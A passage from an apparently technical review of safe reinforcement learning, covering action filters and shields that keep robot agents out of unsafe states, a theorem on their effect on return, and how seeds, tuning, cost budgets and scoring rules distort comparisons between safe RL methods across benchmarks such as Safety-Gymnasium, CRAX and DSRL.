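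Gros and colleagues say that the size of this loss depends on the problem. They don't measure it, but they do propose remedies. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action and normally picks the highest, should instead pick the highest-valued safe action, so that the filter has nothing to correct. Policy gradient methods adjust the policy in the direction that seems to increase return, and a filter can bias their estimate of that direction. Gros and colleagues derive one correction for policies that always choose the same action in a given state and another for policies that choose at random. The paper shows that a filter can reduce return when the learning algorithm ignores it, but leaves open what happens when the algorithm takes the filter into account.

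### A filter that blocks only what it must

Oh and colleagues call the largest set of states from which the agent can avoid failure forever Ω\*. A car that hasn't crashed but can no longer stop or turn in time is already outside this set. An action is safe if it is certain to keep the agent in Ω\*, and the best safe policy uses only safe actions.

A perfect filter φ turns a proposed action a in state s into an executed action φ(s, a), and it meets two conditions:

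- φ(s, a) is a safe action, whatever the agent proposes.
- φ(s, a) = a whenever a is already safe.

Under this definition, the filter can replace an unsafe action with any safe one, such as the nearest safe action or hard braking, as long as the replacement rule stays the same over time.

The filtered decision process treats the filter as part of the environment. The agent may propose any action, and the next state and reward depend on the action that is executed. The agent needs no information about the filter.

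### Three claims and their proof

The theorem assumes that rewards are bounded, that the environment and the filter don't change, and that every training episode starts in Ω\*. It has three parts:

1. **Safe learning.** The agent never leaves Ω\* during training, whatever algorithm it uses.
2. **Convergence.** An algorithm that converges on ordinary decision processes with fixed rules and bounded rewards also converges on the filtered one.
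3. **Optimality.** If a policy's return in the filtered process is within ε of the best possible, then the same policy, run with the same filter, is within ε of the best safe policy.

The first part follows by induction, since the agent starts in the set and every executed action keeps it there. The second part holds because the filtered process is an ordinary decision process, so existing convergence proofs apply. The conditions of those proofs, such as sufficient exploration, must still hold with the filter in place.

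For the third part, let V(s′) be an estimate of the return from the next state s′, let r be the reward and γ the discount factor, and let E denote an average over the possible next states. Then

max over all a of [ r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E V(s′) ] = max over safe a of [ r(s, a) + γ E V(s′) ]

The left side is the best an agent can do behind the filter, and the right side is the best it can do by choosing only safe actions. The left can't be larger, because the filter turns every proposal into a safe action, and it can't be smaller, because every safe action passes through unchanged. The calculation is therefore the same in both problems. In each problem, the optimal values are the only V that the calculation reproduces exactly, so both problems have the same optimal values.

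A month earlier, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) had proved in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* that the best attainable return is the same whether the designer treats the filter as part of the environment or as the last layer of the policy. Oh and colleagues add the comparison with the best policy that never fails, and this comparison requires the largest safe set.

### What the theorem leaves open

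The theorem compares the filtered agent with the best safe policy, not with the best policy overall. For the robot with 4 m of foresight, a perfect filter allows the best safe crossing but can't remove the 5 seconds that the safety requirement adds.

A conservative filter loses more return. The proof still works if "safe actions" is replaced by "actions that the filter allows", as long as the filter passes those actions unchanged and they always keep the agent within the filter's own, smaller safe set. Training then leads towards the best policy that the filter allows. If the robot's filter is designed for weak brakes, more training cannot recover the 10.4 seconds lost to conservatism. Of the three gaps between the free policy and the deployed one, only the last, which comes from learning and interaction, can shrink to zero with more training.

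Many practical filters are conservative because they allow only a convex set of actions, one without holes or gaps, inside the true safe set. Markgraf and colleagues note that designers commonly use this approximation. They assume a convex safe set themselves, so that there is always a single nearest safe action. In the wet-floor example, the safe steering angles lie on both sides of a gap, so a convex filter must exclude those on one side. If it keeps the left, the best attainable return falls from 9 to 6, even for an agent that trains with the filter.

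Real training is also finite, and a filter can make learning harder by turning many proposed actions into the same one, as it did in Kushwaha and Biron's pole-balancing tasks. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing. In their quadrotor illustration, the policy never proposed an action within the safe range, and the corrected actions still missed the best safe one.

The usual remedy, a penalty for each correction, doesn't in principle lower the best attainable return, because the best safe policy can propose safe actions directly and never need correcting. But a learner that explores at random near the edge of the safe range will incur the penalty, and may learn to stay further away. This could explain Markgraf and colleagues' results with A2C, a standard algorithm that randomises its actions. The penalty significantly improved return on a pendulum and a quadrotor that had to stay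 balanced, where the best state lies well inside the safe set, but slightly reduced it on a navigation task, where the shortest path runs close to obstacles.

The theorem doesn't cover a filter that engineers add only at deployment, as in the middle row of the wet-floor table, or an agent that trains with a filter and then runs without it. It also requires that Ω\* isn't empty. If gusts of wind can be arbitrarily strong, for example, there may be no state from which a drone can avoid failure with certainty.

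### A car on two fixed courses

Oh and colleagues tested their approach with the Car robot on two Safety-Gymnasium tasks. In Goal, the robot has to reach a goal without touching four pillars or the surrounding wall. In Circle, it earns reward for driving fast along a circle and must not cross the wall. Only the robot's starting position varies, so an agent can memorise the course.

They trained SAC behind two filters, both of which use a neural-network fallback policy learned in the simulator. The rollout filter works like model predictive shielding, and accepts an action if the fallback policy would then bring the robot safely to a near halt within 100 steps. A stationary Car is safe, so this check is valid, although a better fallback policy would let the filter accept more actions. The value filter compares a learned estimate of safety with a threshold, which gives no guarantee. Neither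 filter is perfect in the theorem's sense.

Each method had five seeds, with 100,000 training steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle. The paper shows the results as curves:

| Method | Return on Goal | Return on Circle | Violations in training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAC with rollout filter | Similar to plain SAC | Highest | None |
| SAC with value filter | Similar to plain SAC | Similar to plain SAC | Some, but fewer than without a filter |
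| Plain SAC | – | – | Most on Circle |
| CPO | Much lower | Very low | Most on Goal |

CPO was unlikely to do well within these training budgets because it needs far more experience than SAC. Ray and colleagues trained it for 10 million steps with the same robot. Its neural network was also smaller, with 64 neurons per layer instead of 256. When Oh and colleagues trained CPO until it converged, it caught up with the other methods on Goal. On Circle it reached about the level of plain SAC, which was below SAC with the rollout filter.

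Plain SAC is the better comparison, but it isn't an estimate of the best unconstrained policy. It also learns to avoid violations, because its episodes end at the first one and the agent loses all later reward. The tie on Goal therefore suggests that the filters lose little return compared with another agent that tries to stay safe, but the safety requirement itself could still reduce return. On Circle, the rollout filter can't have raised the best attainable return, so plain SAC must have fallen short of it. Oh and colleagues suggest that the filter helped by removing crashes from the training data, which left more experience of useful driving.

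The filters also needed training, and the fallback policy took 2 million simulated steps, 20 times the budget for Goal. The violation counts cover only the later training of the task policy. One filter can serve many tasks, as long as the robot's dynamics and the failure states stay the same. Oh and colleagues chose the value filter's threshold by comparing returns and violations at several values, so the results probably overstate that filter's performance somewhat.

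### A learned filter beside the exact answer

Complicated robots rarely have a perfect filter. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) trains one network to estimate the worst harm that will follow an action if the robot then behaves as safely as possible. A second network learns to make the smallest correction that keeps this estimate within the safe range. A PPO agent learns the task from reward alone while the filter corrects its actions. Zhang and colleagues apply the no-loss theorem to an ideal version of this design, and state that the theorem gives no guarantee for the learned filter.

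Their simplest task comes close to a direct test of the theorem, because they could calculate the best safe controller exactly. An object with limited acceleration moves along a line and must stay within 1 unit of the centre, but the reward is highest 2 units away. Returns are negative, so values closer to zero are better:

| Controller | Return | Safe episodes | Points below the best safe controller |
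| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best safe controller | −219.37 | 100% | – |
| PPO trained with an exact filter | −219.40 | 100% | 0.03 |
| FAITH | −220.64 | 100% | 1.27 |
| FAITH, task policy not trained through the filter | −230.45 | 97.5% | 11.08 |
| PPO trained with a simplified filter, cautious setting | −241.39 | 99.95% | 22.02 |
| PPO trained with a simplified filter, loose setting | −187.46 | 0% | −31.91 |

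With the exact filter, PPO lost almost no return, as the theorem predicts. FAITH lost 1.27 points from its learned filter and imperfect training combined. With the cautious setting of the simplified filter, which ignores the limit on acceleration, the agent lost 22 points even though it had trained with that filter. Training inside a filter therefore doesn't make up for a poor filter.

The loose setting was never safe, but it shows that an unsafe policy can earn at least 31.9 points more than the best safe one. The safety requirement therefore reduces return at least 25 times as much as FAITH's own shortcomings do. Few experiments can separate these two losses, because doing so requires both the best safe return and a good unsafe policy.

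On the Car robot's Circle task, Zhang and colleagues had no exact answer to compare with. Over three seeds, FAITH had a return of 19.20 with no violations. When the task policy didn't train through the filter, return fell to 8.96, with a standard deviation of 5.21, and 1.6% of episodes were unsafe. A new task policy trained with FAITH's finished filter reached 18.46, again with no violations. This last result supports the idea that engineers can build a filter once and reuse it.

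### A humanoid that walks and a humanoid that falls

Zhang and colleagues then tested FAITH on a simulated humanoid with 29 joints that had to keep out of protected areas, such as the space around a person. They compared it with an unfiltered walking policy, and with the same policy behind a barrier filter that treats the robot as a simple moving body. In the second task, the robot received a push at the start of each episode. Each result covers 4,096 episodes:

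| Controller | Walking, return | Walking, safe | Pushed, return | Pushed, safe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No filter | 2,428 | 80.4% | 123.2 | 21.5% |
| Barrier filter, strictest | 2,094 | 99.95% | 115.5 | 84.5% |
| Barrier filter, α = 1 | 2,362 | 99.7% | 117.1 | 78.6% |
| FAITH | 2,365 | 99.95% | 80.0 | 85.5% |

In the walking task, FAITH's return was only 2.6% lower than the unfiltered policy's. The strictest barrier filter was equally safe, but its return was 13.8% lower. With α = 1, the barrier filter had nearly the same return as FAITH but failed in about 12 episodes, compared with 2 for FAITH. The barrier filter was applied to a policy trained without it, so a well-chosen filter added after training can also preserve most of the return when the task rarely conflicts with safety.

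When the robot was pushed, however, FAITH's return was 35% below the unfiltered policy's, because the robot learned to give up its balance and fall away from the protected area. The strictest barrier filter's return was only 6% below the unfiltered policy's, and it was safe 0.9 percentage points less often than FAITH, a difference small enough to be chance. In the episodes where every method failed, FAITH's robot intruded a little less far into the protected area on average.

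The theorem doesn't apply to episodes in which a push makes a violation unavoidable, since they start outside the largest safe set. FAITH's rule for such cases is to reduce the predicted harm as far as possible regardless of reward, which may account for part of the lost return.

### A filter that loosens as it learns

FAITH learns from unsafe experience in a simulator. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, try to limit failures even while the filter is still learning. Their method, Dyna-SAuR, works in rounds:

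1. It trains a model of the robot's motion on the data collected so far. The model consists of several networks, and where they disagree, its predictions are uncertain.
2. It trains a filter inside this model to avoid both failures and uncertain regions.
3. It trains a task policy behind the filter, partly in the model and partly in the real environment, and adds the new data to the old.

With more data, the uncertain regions shrink and the next filter can allow more. The agent therefore trains under a series of filters, each with its own best attainable policy. The no-loss theorem assumes a fixed filter, so it applies at most to training within one round. Each round also starts both policies from scratch, which avoids carrying over behavior learned under a stricter filter but takes more computation.

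Eisele and colleagues tested Dyna-SAuR on two tasks with ten seeds each. In the first, a cart has to carry an upright pole to a goal near the end of its track. In the second, a two-legged robot has to walk without falling or jumping too high. Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures than any of the three comparison methods, with at most one failure per seed on the cart task. Its return was the highest of the safe methods on the cart task and about equal to PPO-Lagrangian's on the walking task.

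On both tasks, Dyna-SAuR still had a lower return than Infoprop-Dyna, an unfiltered method that also learns a model. Some of that difference must come from the safety requirement. For example, the height limit on the walking robot rules out the high jumps that would otherwise increase its return. The experiments don't show how much of the rest is due to conservatism.

The experiments do show that conservatism affects return. On the cart task, return rose from round to round as the model's predictions became certain for more of the track. On the walking task, the region with certain predictions grew less and return stagnated. Eisele and colleagues regard this as a limitation of the method in complicated systems.

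An ablation that removed one component at a time gives more direct evidence. The filter's training normally includes a small penalty for blocking more actions than necessary. Without this penalty, the cart's filter still prevented failures, but return was lower. Both versions had to meet the same safety requirement, so the difference comes from the filter's excess caution and its effect on learning. On the walking task, removing the penalty lowered return and increased failures.

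The filter's form probably adds some conservatism. It divides the possible actions with a single flat boundary and allows only those on one side, so in the wet-floor example it would have to block either the left or the right turn. Training the agent with the filter couldn't restore the blocked turn.

The low failure counts also leave out the data Dyna-SAuR needs to build its first filter. Eisele and colleagues collected 30,000 steps for the cart and 4 million for the walking robot, using controllers that kept the robots balanced but without safety constraints. Each later round added 40,000 steps, so the walking robot's initial data equals 100 rounds of filtered training. Eisele and colleagues gave the two safe comparison methods the same number of practice steps before counting their failures.

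## CRAX: what seeds, tuning and budgets do to a ranking

Many of the experiments described so far used between three and ten random seeds. More runs would give firmer results, but most simulators are too slow to make them practical. *CRAX* is fast enough because it runs both the physics and the learning on a graphics processor. Tomilin, who also led the work on HASARD, and new colleagues used it to measure how much a ranking of safe methods depends on seeds, tuning and budgets. They did not test certified layers, but the same choices affect any comparison between an agent with a layer and one without.

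### Eight tasks and a count of wins

In three of the eight tasks, the Point robot reaches goals, pushes a block or drives in a circle. In the other five, a robot arm reaches for a target among hazards, a humanoid moves within a speed limit or beneath a low ceiling, a two-legged walker steps around hazards, and a six-legged spider walks with some of its feet off the ground. Each task has three difficulty levels, making 24 settings.

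Tomilin and colleagues trained each method for 500 million steps with ten seeds. The full set of experiments takes two weeks on one GPU, and they estimate the same experiments would take almost a year on Safety-Gymnasium.

The cost budget is 25 per episode, as in Safety Gym, but episodes last between 200 and 2,000 steps. If every unsafe step had a cost of 1, the budget would allow an agent to be unsafe for 12.5% of the steps in the shortest episodes and 1.25% in the longest. On some tasks the cost also depends on how serious the violation is, so a foot that grazes a hazard has a lower cost than one that lands in the middle.

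A method wins a setting if it has the highest return of all the methods whose average cost is below 25:

| Method | Treatment of cost | Wins | Settings within budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | Ignores it | 2 | 12% |
| PPOCost | Subtracts it from the reward | 1 | 50% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Adjusts a penalty weight by gradient ascent | 2 | 96% |
| PPOPID | Adjusts the weight with the PID update | 1 | 79% |
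| PPOSauté | Tells the agent how much budget is left | 1 | 25% |
| P3O | Raises a penalty while cost exceeds the budget | 8 | 71% |
| FOCOPS | Limits how far each update can change the policy | 6 | 83% |
| CRPO | Reduces cost when over budget, otherwise raises reward | 3 | 58% |

PPO-Lagrangian was the most reliable method but seldom the best. It exceeded the budget once, with a cost of 25.3. P3O won most often but exceeded the budget in seven settings, with costs between 25.2 and 29.0. Each overrun counts as one failure regardless of size, so these small ones count the same as unconstrained PPO's cost of 1,245 on one of the speed-limit settings.

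Several wins depend on the strict cost cut-off. On the easiest level of Point Goal, FOCOPS had a higher return than PPO-Lagrangian (37.2 against 34.3) but lost because its cost was just over budget, at 25.1 against 24.9. Allowing costs up to 5% over budget would raise CRPO's share of settings within budget from 58% to 83% and its wins from three to five, while PPO-Lagrangian would drop from two wins to one. Goodall and Belardinelli are more lenient, counting RECREG as meeting the safety requirement in media streaming up to measurement error, although it fell 0.9 percentage points short.

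A method can also win with a return close to zero. On the hardest level of the spider task, P3O won with a return of 0.1 because every other method within the budget had 0.0. PPO had a return of 15.6 but exceeded the budget.

The number of wins also depends on which algorithms are compared. Without CRPO, PPOCost would have three wins instead of one. The choice of tasks can change the winner too. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) trained agents on recorded data with ten algorithms, then ranked the algorithms on random subsets of 10 to 15 of their 57 continuous-control datasets. The winner on a subset differed from the overall winner about 20–25% of the time.

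*The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) advises against aggregate results partly because rankings vary from one environment to another. FOCOPS, for example, won all three levels of the block-pushing task, but on the easiest speed-limit setting its return was less than a tenth of PPO-Lagrangian's.

### Three runs that happen to agree

To study the effect of seeds, Tomilin and colleagues trained every method 20 times on the easiest level of each of the eight tasks, then calculated 95% confidence intervals from different numbers of runs. Averaged over the tasks, the interval was about ±90% of the mean with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. With ten seeds, it was about ±5% on the easiest tasks and ±30% on the hardest.

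These figures each describe a single method. The difference between two methods is less certain because both scores vary. If each score has a margin of 22% and the means are similar, the margin on the difference is about 31%, so a 10% drop in return caused by a safety layer could not be distinguished from noise.

On two tasks, Reacher Reach and Point Push, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to agree and the later ones did not. This is likely when training usually works but sometimes fails completely. Suppose a method gets a return of 100 in 80% of runs and 10 in the rest, for a true average of 82. The chance that three runs all succeed is about half, and the experimenter would then report a return of 100 with no apparent uncertainty. With ten runs, the chance falls to 11%.

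On Reacher Reach, P3O's return was 31.4 in a three-seed tuning experiment and 98.6 in the ten-seed main results, with the same settings and training length. PPOSauté's return was 24.8 in the tuning experiment and 176.6 in the main results, and the higher return gave it its only win. All five methods that appear in both experiments did better in the main results, which suggests that the seeds were not the only difference.

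Even ten seeds may be too few for a reliable interval. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, ran eight algorithms on 14 simple environments, repeating each combination about 334,000 times to estimate the true averages almost exactly. They then simulated smaller studies from these runs and checked how often the usual 95% intervals contained the true average. They concluded that such intervals need at least 100 seeds per algorithm and environment to be trustworthy, although many highly cited papers had used one, three or five.

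### One setting changes the leader

More seeds don't make up for a method's poor settings. Tomilin and colleagues took most of their settings from an existing version of PPO that its developers had tuned for walking and running without constraints. They then varied one setting at a time on three tasks, with three seeds each.

The most striking result came from PPO's clipping threshold, which limits how much the policy can change in one update. Lowering it from 0.3 to 0.1 had the following effect on Point Push:

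| Method | Return at 0.3 | Return at 0.1 | Cost at 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 25.3 | 81.2 | 24.9 |
| PPOPID | 31.4 | 81.4 | 25.1 |
| P3O | 34.0 | 82.1 | 25.9 |

FOCOPS, which ranked first on this task in the main results, doesn't use the threshold. Its return in the same experiment was 50.3 with its standard settings, and its best settings reached 71.2 in longer runs. All three PPO-based methods therefore overtook it, although only PPO-Lagrangian did so with a cost strictly below 25.

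The change also reverses the apparent effect of the safety constraint on return. In the main results, unconstrained PPO had a return of 64.5 on this task, and PPO-Lagrangian's was 59% lower. With the lower threshold, PPO-Lagrangian's return was 26% higher than PPO's 64.5, even after shorter training. PPO's standard settings must therefore have been poor for this task as well. Tomilin and colleagues don't report PPO with the lower threshold, which would be the right baseline for the tuned agent.

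An experimenter looking only at cost would not have noticed the problem. With almost every setting tested, the costs of PPO-Lagrangian, PPOPID and FOCOPS stayed within about 1.5 of the budget on Point Push and Point Goal. An agent can therefore stay close to its budget while earning less than a third of the return it could earn with better settings.

Omi and colleagues found that such effects are common. In 92% of their algorithm-dataset combinations, scores varied more between settings than between seeds. Among the best quarter of settings, the two kinds of variation were about equal, so seeds matter more once a method is well tuned. Most of the improvement on continuous-control tasks came within the first 25 to 50 settings, but the ranking of the algorithms took longer to settle. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends giving every algorithm a comparable chance to perform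 well, which does not necessarily mean using the same settings for all of them.

### When the limit doesn't bind

On the easiest levels of the low-ceiling and walker tasks, unconstrained PPO had average costs of 20.2 and 15.0. Both are within the budget even though PPO ignores cost, so these levels don't test whether an agent can satisfy the constraint. The same is true of the second level of the walker task. PPO won two of these three settings.

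A safe method can still lose return on such a task. PPO-Lagrangian's return in the easiest low-ceiling setting was 47% lower than PPO's. The requirement can't have reduced it, so the cause must be learning, noise or the implementation. One possible cause is that CRAX adjusts the penalty weight according to cost per step. A humanoid that falls after 100 steps with a cost of 5 is well within the episode budget, but it has accumulated cost at twice the permitted rate, so the weight rises.

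A limit can bind and still have little effect on return. Tomilin and colleagues plotted one episode of Point Goal, in which PPO drove straight through the hazards and reached 33 goals, while CRPO steered around most of them and reached 31. Averaged over the ten seeds, CRPO's return was 9% lower than PPO's and its cost was 75% lower. The loss in return is small because a short detour usually avoids the hazards.

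The hardest version of the circle task has no such detour. The robot earns the most reward by circling at a target radius that lies outside the permitted area. The robot trained with PPO stayed outside for the whole episode, while the one trained with CRPO drove a tighter loop inside. CRPO's average return was 47% lower than PPO's, and its cost was still 25.3.

Tomilin and colleagues also trained PPO-Lagrangian with budgets of 15 and 35. Tightening the budget from 25 to 15 lowered return by much more than loosening it to 35 raised it. Part of this asymmetry can arise because a looser budget no longer constrains the agent. In the easiest low-ceiling setting, for example, PPO's cost of 20.2 exceeds a budget of 15 but not 25 or 35, so moving from 25 to 35 shouldn't make any difference. Spoor and colleagues found a nearly linear relationship between return and cost in their penalty sweeps, so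 the asymmetry may not hold for other tasks. Still, it suggests that a straight line through results at 25 and 35 is an unreliable way to estimate the return at a budget of zero.

### Two measures of training

Two methods can finish with the same return and cost after very different training. CRAX therefore has two further metrics, both averaged over the whole of training:

reward efficiency = average return / best final return

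cumulative violation = average of max(cost − d, 0) / d

The best final return is the highest that any constrained method reached on the task, and d is the budget. An agent that reaches this return almost at once has an efficiency near 1, and one that climbs to it steadily from zero has an efficiency of 0.5. Efficiency is measured relative to the best final return, so a new method that raises that return lowers the efficiency of the others.

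Cumulative violation counts only the excess over the budget. Ray and colleagues' cost rate, by contrast, lets caution in one period make up for danger in another. With a budget of 25:

| Cost per episode during training | Average cost | Cumulative violation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 throughout | 25 | 0 |
| 50 in the first half, 0 in the second | 25 | 0.5 |
| 0 throughout | 0 | 0 |

The first two agents have the same average cost, but only the second exceeded its budget. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, criticise earlier theoretical guarantees for allowing this offsetting, because it lets the agent be unsafe while it learns. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) applies a measure without offsetting to a quadrotor and a building. The competing methods' policies exceeded the budget about four times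 as often as the new method's on the quadrotor and nine times as often on the building.

The ranking of the methods depends on which CRAX metric is used. P3O had the highest average efficiency, 0.59, compared with 0.51 for PPO-Lagrangian and 0.48 for PPOPID. But of the four methods compared, it also had the most cumulative violation on every task except Point Circle. On the easiest speed-limit setting, its cost exceeded the budget by more than 25 on average during training, although its final policy complied. PPO-Lagrangian and PPOPID had almost the same final return on that setting, but PPOPID violated the budget less during training, as it did on every task where either method violated the budget.

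Cumulative violation is less useful than the cost rate for evaluating a certified layer. The first and third agents in the table both have zero cumulative violation, although one is unsafe in every episode and the other is never unsafe.

### What this means for tests of certified layers

A safety layer with a valid certificate has no violations with any seed, but its effect on return varies between runs. Experimenters can avoid some of this variation, and detect much smaller losses, by testing different filters on the same trained agent, as Yang and Ben-Larbi did with their spacecraft. If the agent trains with the filter, each comparison needs many training runs, and both the filtered and the unfiltered agent need tuning. Reward and safety must also conflict in the task, or even a poor layer will seem not to reduce return. In the three CRAX settings where a budget of 25 doesn't bind, PPO's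 cost is still well above zero, so a budget of zero would bind.

Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, meet several of these conditions. Their simulated vehicle has to follow a path that swings 2.5 m to either side, but must stay within 1.8 m of the centre. They trained each method with ten seeds and tested every trained agent in 1,000 episodes. Their certified layer uses a backup policy, either designed by hand or learned:

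| Method | Sideways error, 95% interval | Safe episodes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SAC with a small penalty | 0.53 m (0.34–0.96) | 1.8% |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 0.52 m (0.40–0.66) | 30% |
| CPO | 2.51 m (1.66–7.29) | 64% |
| Certified, hand-designed backup | 0.97 m (0.97–0.98) | 100% |
| Certified, learned backup | 0.53 m (0.52–0.54) | 100% |

The two certified agents faced the same safety requirement, and their intervals are far apart. The backup policy therefore caused the 0.44 m difference, by adding conservatism and affecting learning.

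The limit alone accounts for roughly two thirds of the error of the certified agent with the learned backup. A vehicle that followed the path perfectly within the limit, and stayed at the 1.8 m line whenever the path went further, would still have a root-mean-square error of about 0.35 m. The lightly penalised agents had the same error as the certified agent even though they broke the limit in 98% of episodes, so they are a poor guide to what an agent could achieve without it.

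## Why losses reported in different papers do not line up

Yun and colleagues measured the effect of a poor backup policy in metres. Other researchers have used points per game, the share of goals reached or a percentage of another agent's return. The table lists ten results, and its last column gives the part of the total loss that each mostly reflects: the safety requirement itself, conservatism, or learning and interaction.

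| Study | Safety layer | Baseline | Metric | Difference | What it mostly reflects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yang and Ben-Larbi, spacecraft | Barrier filter, cautious setting | Same agent, no filter | Return | −12.5% | Conservatism |
| *FAITH*, object on a line | Learned filter | Best safe controller | Return | −1.27 points | Conservatism and learning |
| Brorholt and colleagues, gravity | Shield with estimated probabilities | Shield with true probabilities | Reward without violation penalty | −58% | Conservatism and learning |
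| Li and Bastani, hardest task | Robust shield | Unshielded policy | Probability of reaching the goal | About −20% | All three together |
| Emam and colleagues, wheeled robot | Robust barrier filter | Agent trained without obstacles | Return | −54% | Learning |
| Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, real drone | Predictive filter in training and flight | Same filter, in flight only | Return | +20% | Learning and interaction |
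| Banerjee and colleagues, 13 tasks | Backup policy with planned recovery | Backup policy that brakes | Sum of returns | +29% | Learning and interaction |
| Jansen and colleagues, one ghost | Shield | Weak unshielded learner | Score with capture penalty | +895 points | The baseline's shortfall |
| Mankowitz and colleagues, six tasks | None (robust training) | Non-robust training | Return on perturbed models | +9% | None of the three, as the tests left out the nominal model |
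| Ray and colleagues, 18 tasks | None (PPO-Lagrangian) | Unconstrained PPO | Normalised return | −76% | The requirement and learning |

Sorting these results by size would not rank the safety layers. The largest percentage loss comes from a method without a certificate. In the *FAITH*, Brorholt, Pizarro Bejarano and Banerjee experiments, both sides of the comparison faced the same safety requirement, so the difference between them excludes any return lost to the requirement itself.

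### Three policies, three winners

The result can depend on the scoring rule even when the task and policies are the same. Suppose policy A runs behind a certified layer and has a return of 80 and a cost of 0. Policy B has a return of 95 and a cost of 20, and policy C has a return of 100 and a cost of 60.

| Scoring rule | A | B | C | Winner | A against its best rival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
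| Return alone | 80 | 95 | 100 | C | −20% |
| No violations allowed | 80 | out | out | A | no rival left |
| Budget of 25 | 80 | 95 | out | B | −16% |
| Return minus 0.1 × cost | 80 | 93 | 94 | C | −15% |
| Return minus 0.5 × cost | 80 | 85 | 70 | B | −6% |
| Return minus 1 × cost | 80 | 75 | 40 | A | +7% |

When the score subtracts a weighted cost, C scores highest if the weight is below 0.125, B if it is between 0.125 and 0.75, and A if it is above 0.75. Evaluators have to choose the weight, and their choice can turn a 20% loss into a gain.

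The choice of scoring rule also partly explains why shields raised the score in Pac-Man and lowered it in the gravity task.

### One limit for every task

The cost limit matters as much as the scoring rule. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) study agents that have to learn the cost from a labeller. The labeller marks which of two attempts was safer and whether each stayed within the limit. In the robot tasks, the labeller is a program that knows the true cost.

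Li and colleagues compare their method, PbCRL, with PPO-Lagrangian trained on the true cost. The difference in return estimates how much the agent loses by having to learn the constraint. They normally set a higher limit for harder tasks, such as 35 for Push and 40 for Button. In an additional experiment they used a limit of 20 for every task:

| Task | Limit | Return, true cost | Return, learned cost | Loss |
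| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Push | 35 | 4.77 | 3.20 | 33% |
| Push | 20 | 1.81 | 1.77 | 2% |
| Button | 40 | 8.96 | 8.73 | 3% |
| Button | 20 | 2.62 | 1.78 | 32% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the uniform limit pushed returns on Push and Button to near zero for all four methods they tested and made the methods indistinguishable. The Push results support this, since the four returns ranged from 1.07 to 4.77 under the higher limit and only from 0.73 to 1.90 under the lower one.

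On Button, however, the loss from learning the constraint grew from 3% with the task-specific limit to 32% with the uniform limit. The task-specific results alone would suggest that learning the constraint hurts on Push and hardly matters on Button, but the uniform-limit results would suggest the opposite. The paper gives no standard deviations for the uniform limit, so some of this reversal may be noise.

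On three running and walking tasks, the uniform cost limit was 20, four times the usual limit of 5. Under the looser limit, PPO-Lagrangian's cost rose to about 20, but its return rose by at most 7%.

A certified layer has a limit of zero on every task, so its designers can't adjust that limit to the task's difficulty, but they can still choose the limit for the baselines. The layer will look excellent if the baselines' limit is so low that they collapse, and poor if the limit is generous on a task like Button.

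### What an average lets through

Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning (DSRL) is a benchmark for agents that learn only from recorded episodes. Like Safety-Gymnasium, it divides a policy's average cost by the cost limit and counts the policy as safe if the result is at most 1. Keswani and colleagues follow this protocol even though their method, FOCAL, estimates for each state whether the agent can still avoid every future violation.

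Averaging over training runs can hide a failure. On the harder Car Goal task, FOCAL's normalised cost averaged 0.65 over three runs, which the protocol counts as safe, but the standard deviation was 1.10. Since cost can't be negative, these figures are possible only if one run averaged almost twice the limit and the other two had almost no cost.

Counting every method under the cost limit as safe also ignores differences in cost among those methods. On the driving tasks, FOCAL and an older method called FISOR had nearly the same average return, 0.35 and 0.36. Both count as safe, although FOCAL's cost was 2.8 times as high.

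Papers that share the protocol don't always share the limit. Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a limit of 20 on a task where a car drives in circles, and Keswani and colleagues use 5. Both papers tested the constrained decision transformer, a model that takes a target return and a target cost as inputs:

| Study | Limit | Normalised cost | Cost per episode | Normalised return | Verdict |
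| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wachi and colleagues | 20 | 0.98 | 19.6 | 0.73 | Safe |
| Keswani and colleagues | 5 | 2.19 | 11.0 | 0.71 | Unsafe |

The agent with the lower cost is the one that failed.

A proof of safety may cover only the average cost. Wachi and colleagues' method adjusts the target return and target cost of a finished policy. It starts from targets known to be safe, predicts the average cost of other targets with a Gaussian process, and tries only those whose predicted upper bound is within the limit. They prove that, with high probability, every policy the method tries has an average cost within the limit. On a task where a drone flies in circles, the resulting policy had an average cost of 18 per episode, whereas a shield or barrier filter whose certificate covers every step would have allowed none.

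DSRL's normalised return can also distort percentage losses. It rescales returns so that the lowest episode return in the recorded data is 0 and the highest is 1. Suppose two policies have returns of 100 and 90, a loss of 10%. If the recorded returns range from 20 to 120, the normalised returns are 0.8 and 0.7, and the loss appears to be 12.5%. If the data also contained one episode with a return of −80, the normalised returns would be 0.9 and 0.85, and the loss would appear to be 5.6%.

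### How long a violation lasts

Two agents with the same total cost can break the rules in different ways. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) describes two agents that try to get close to the centre of a forbidden circle. Their total costs are similar, but one agent spends eight steps in a row inside the circle and the other never more than three. Eckel and colleagues argue that the longer violation is more harmful and teaches the agent less about where the boundary lies.

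They propose a metric called expected maximum consecutive cost steps. The calculation has three steps:

1. For each training episode, find the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps and divide it by the length of the episode.
2. Keep the highest value in each batch of episodes that the agent collects between updates.
3. For each third of training, average the worst 10% of these batch values.

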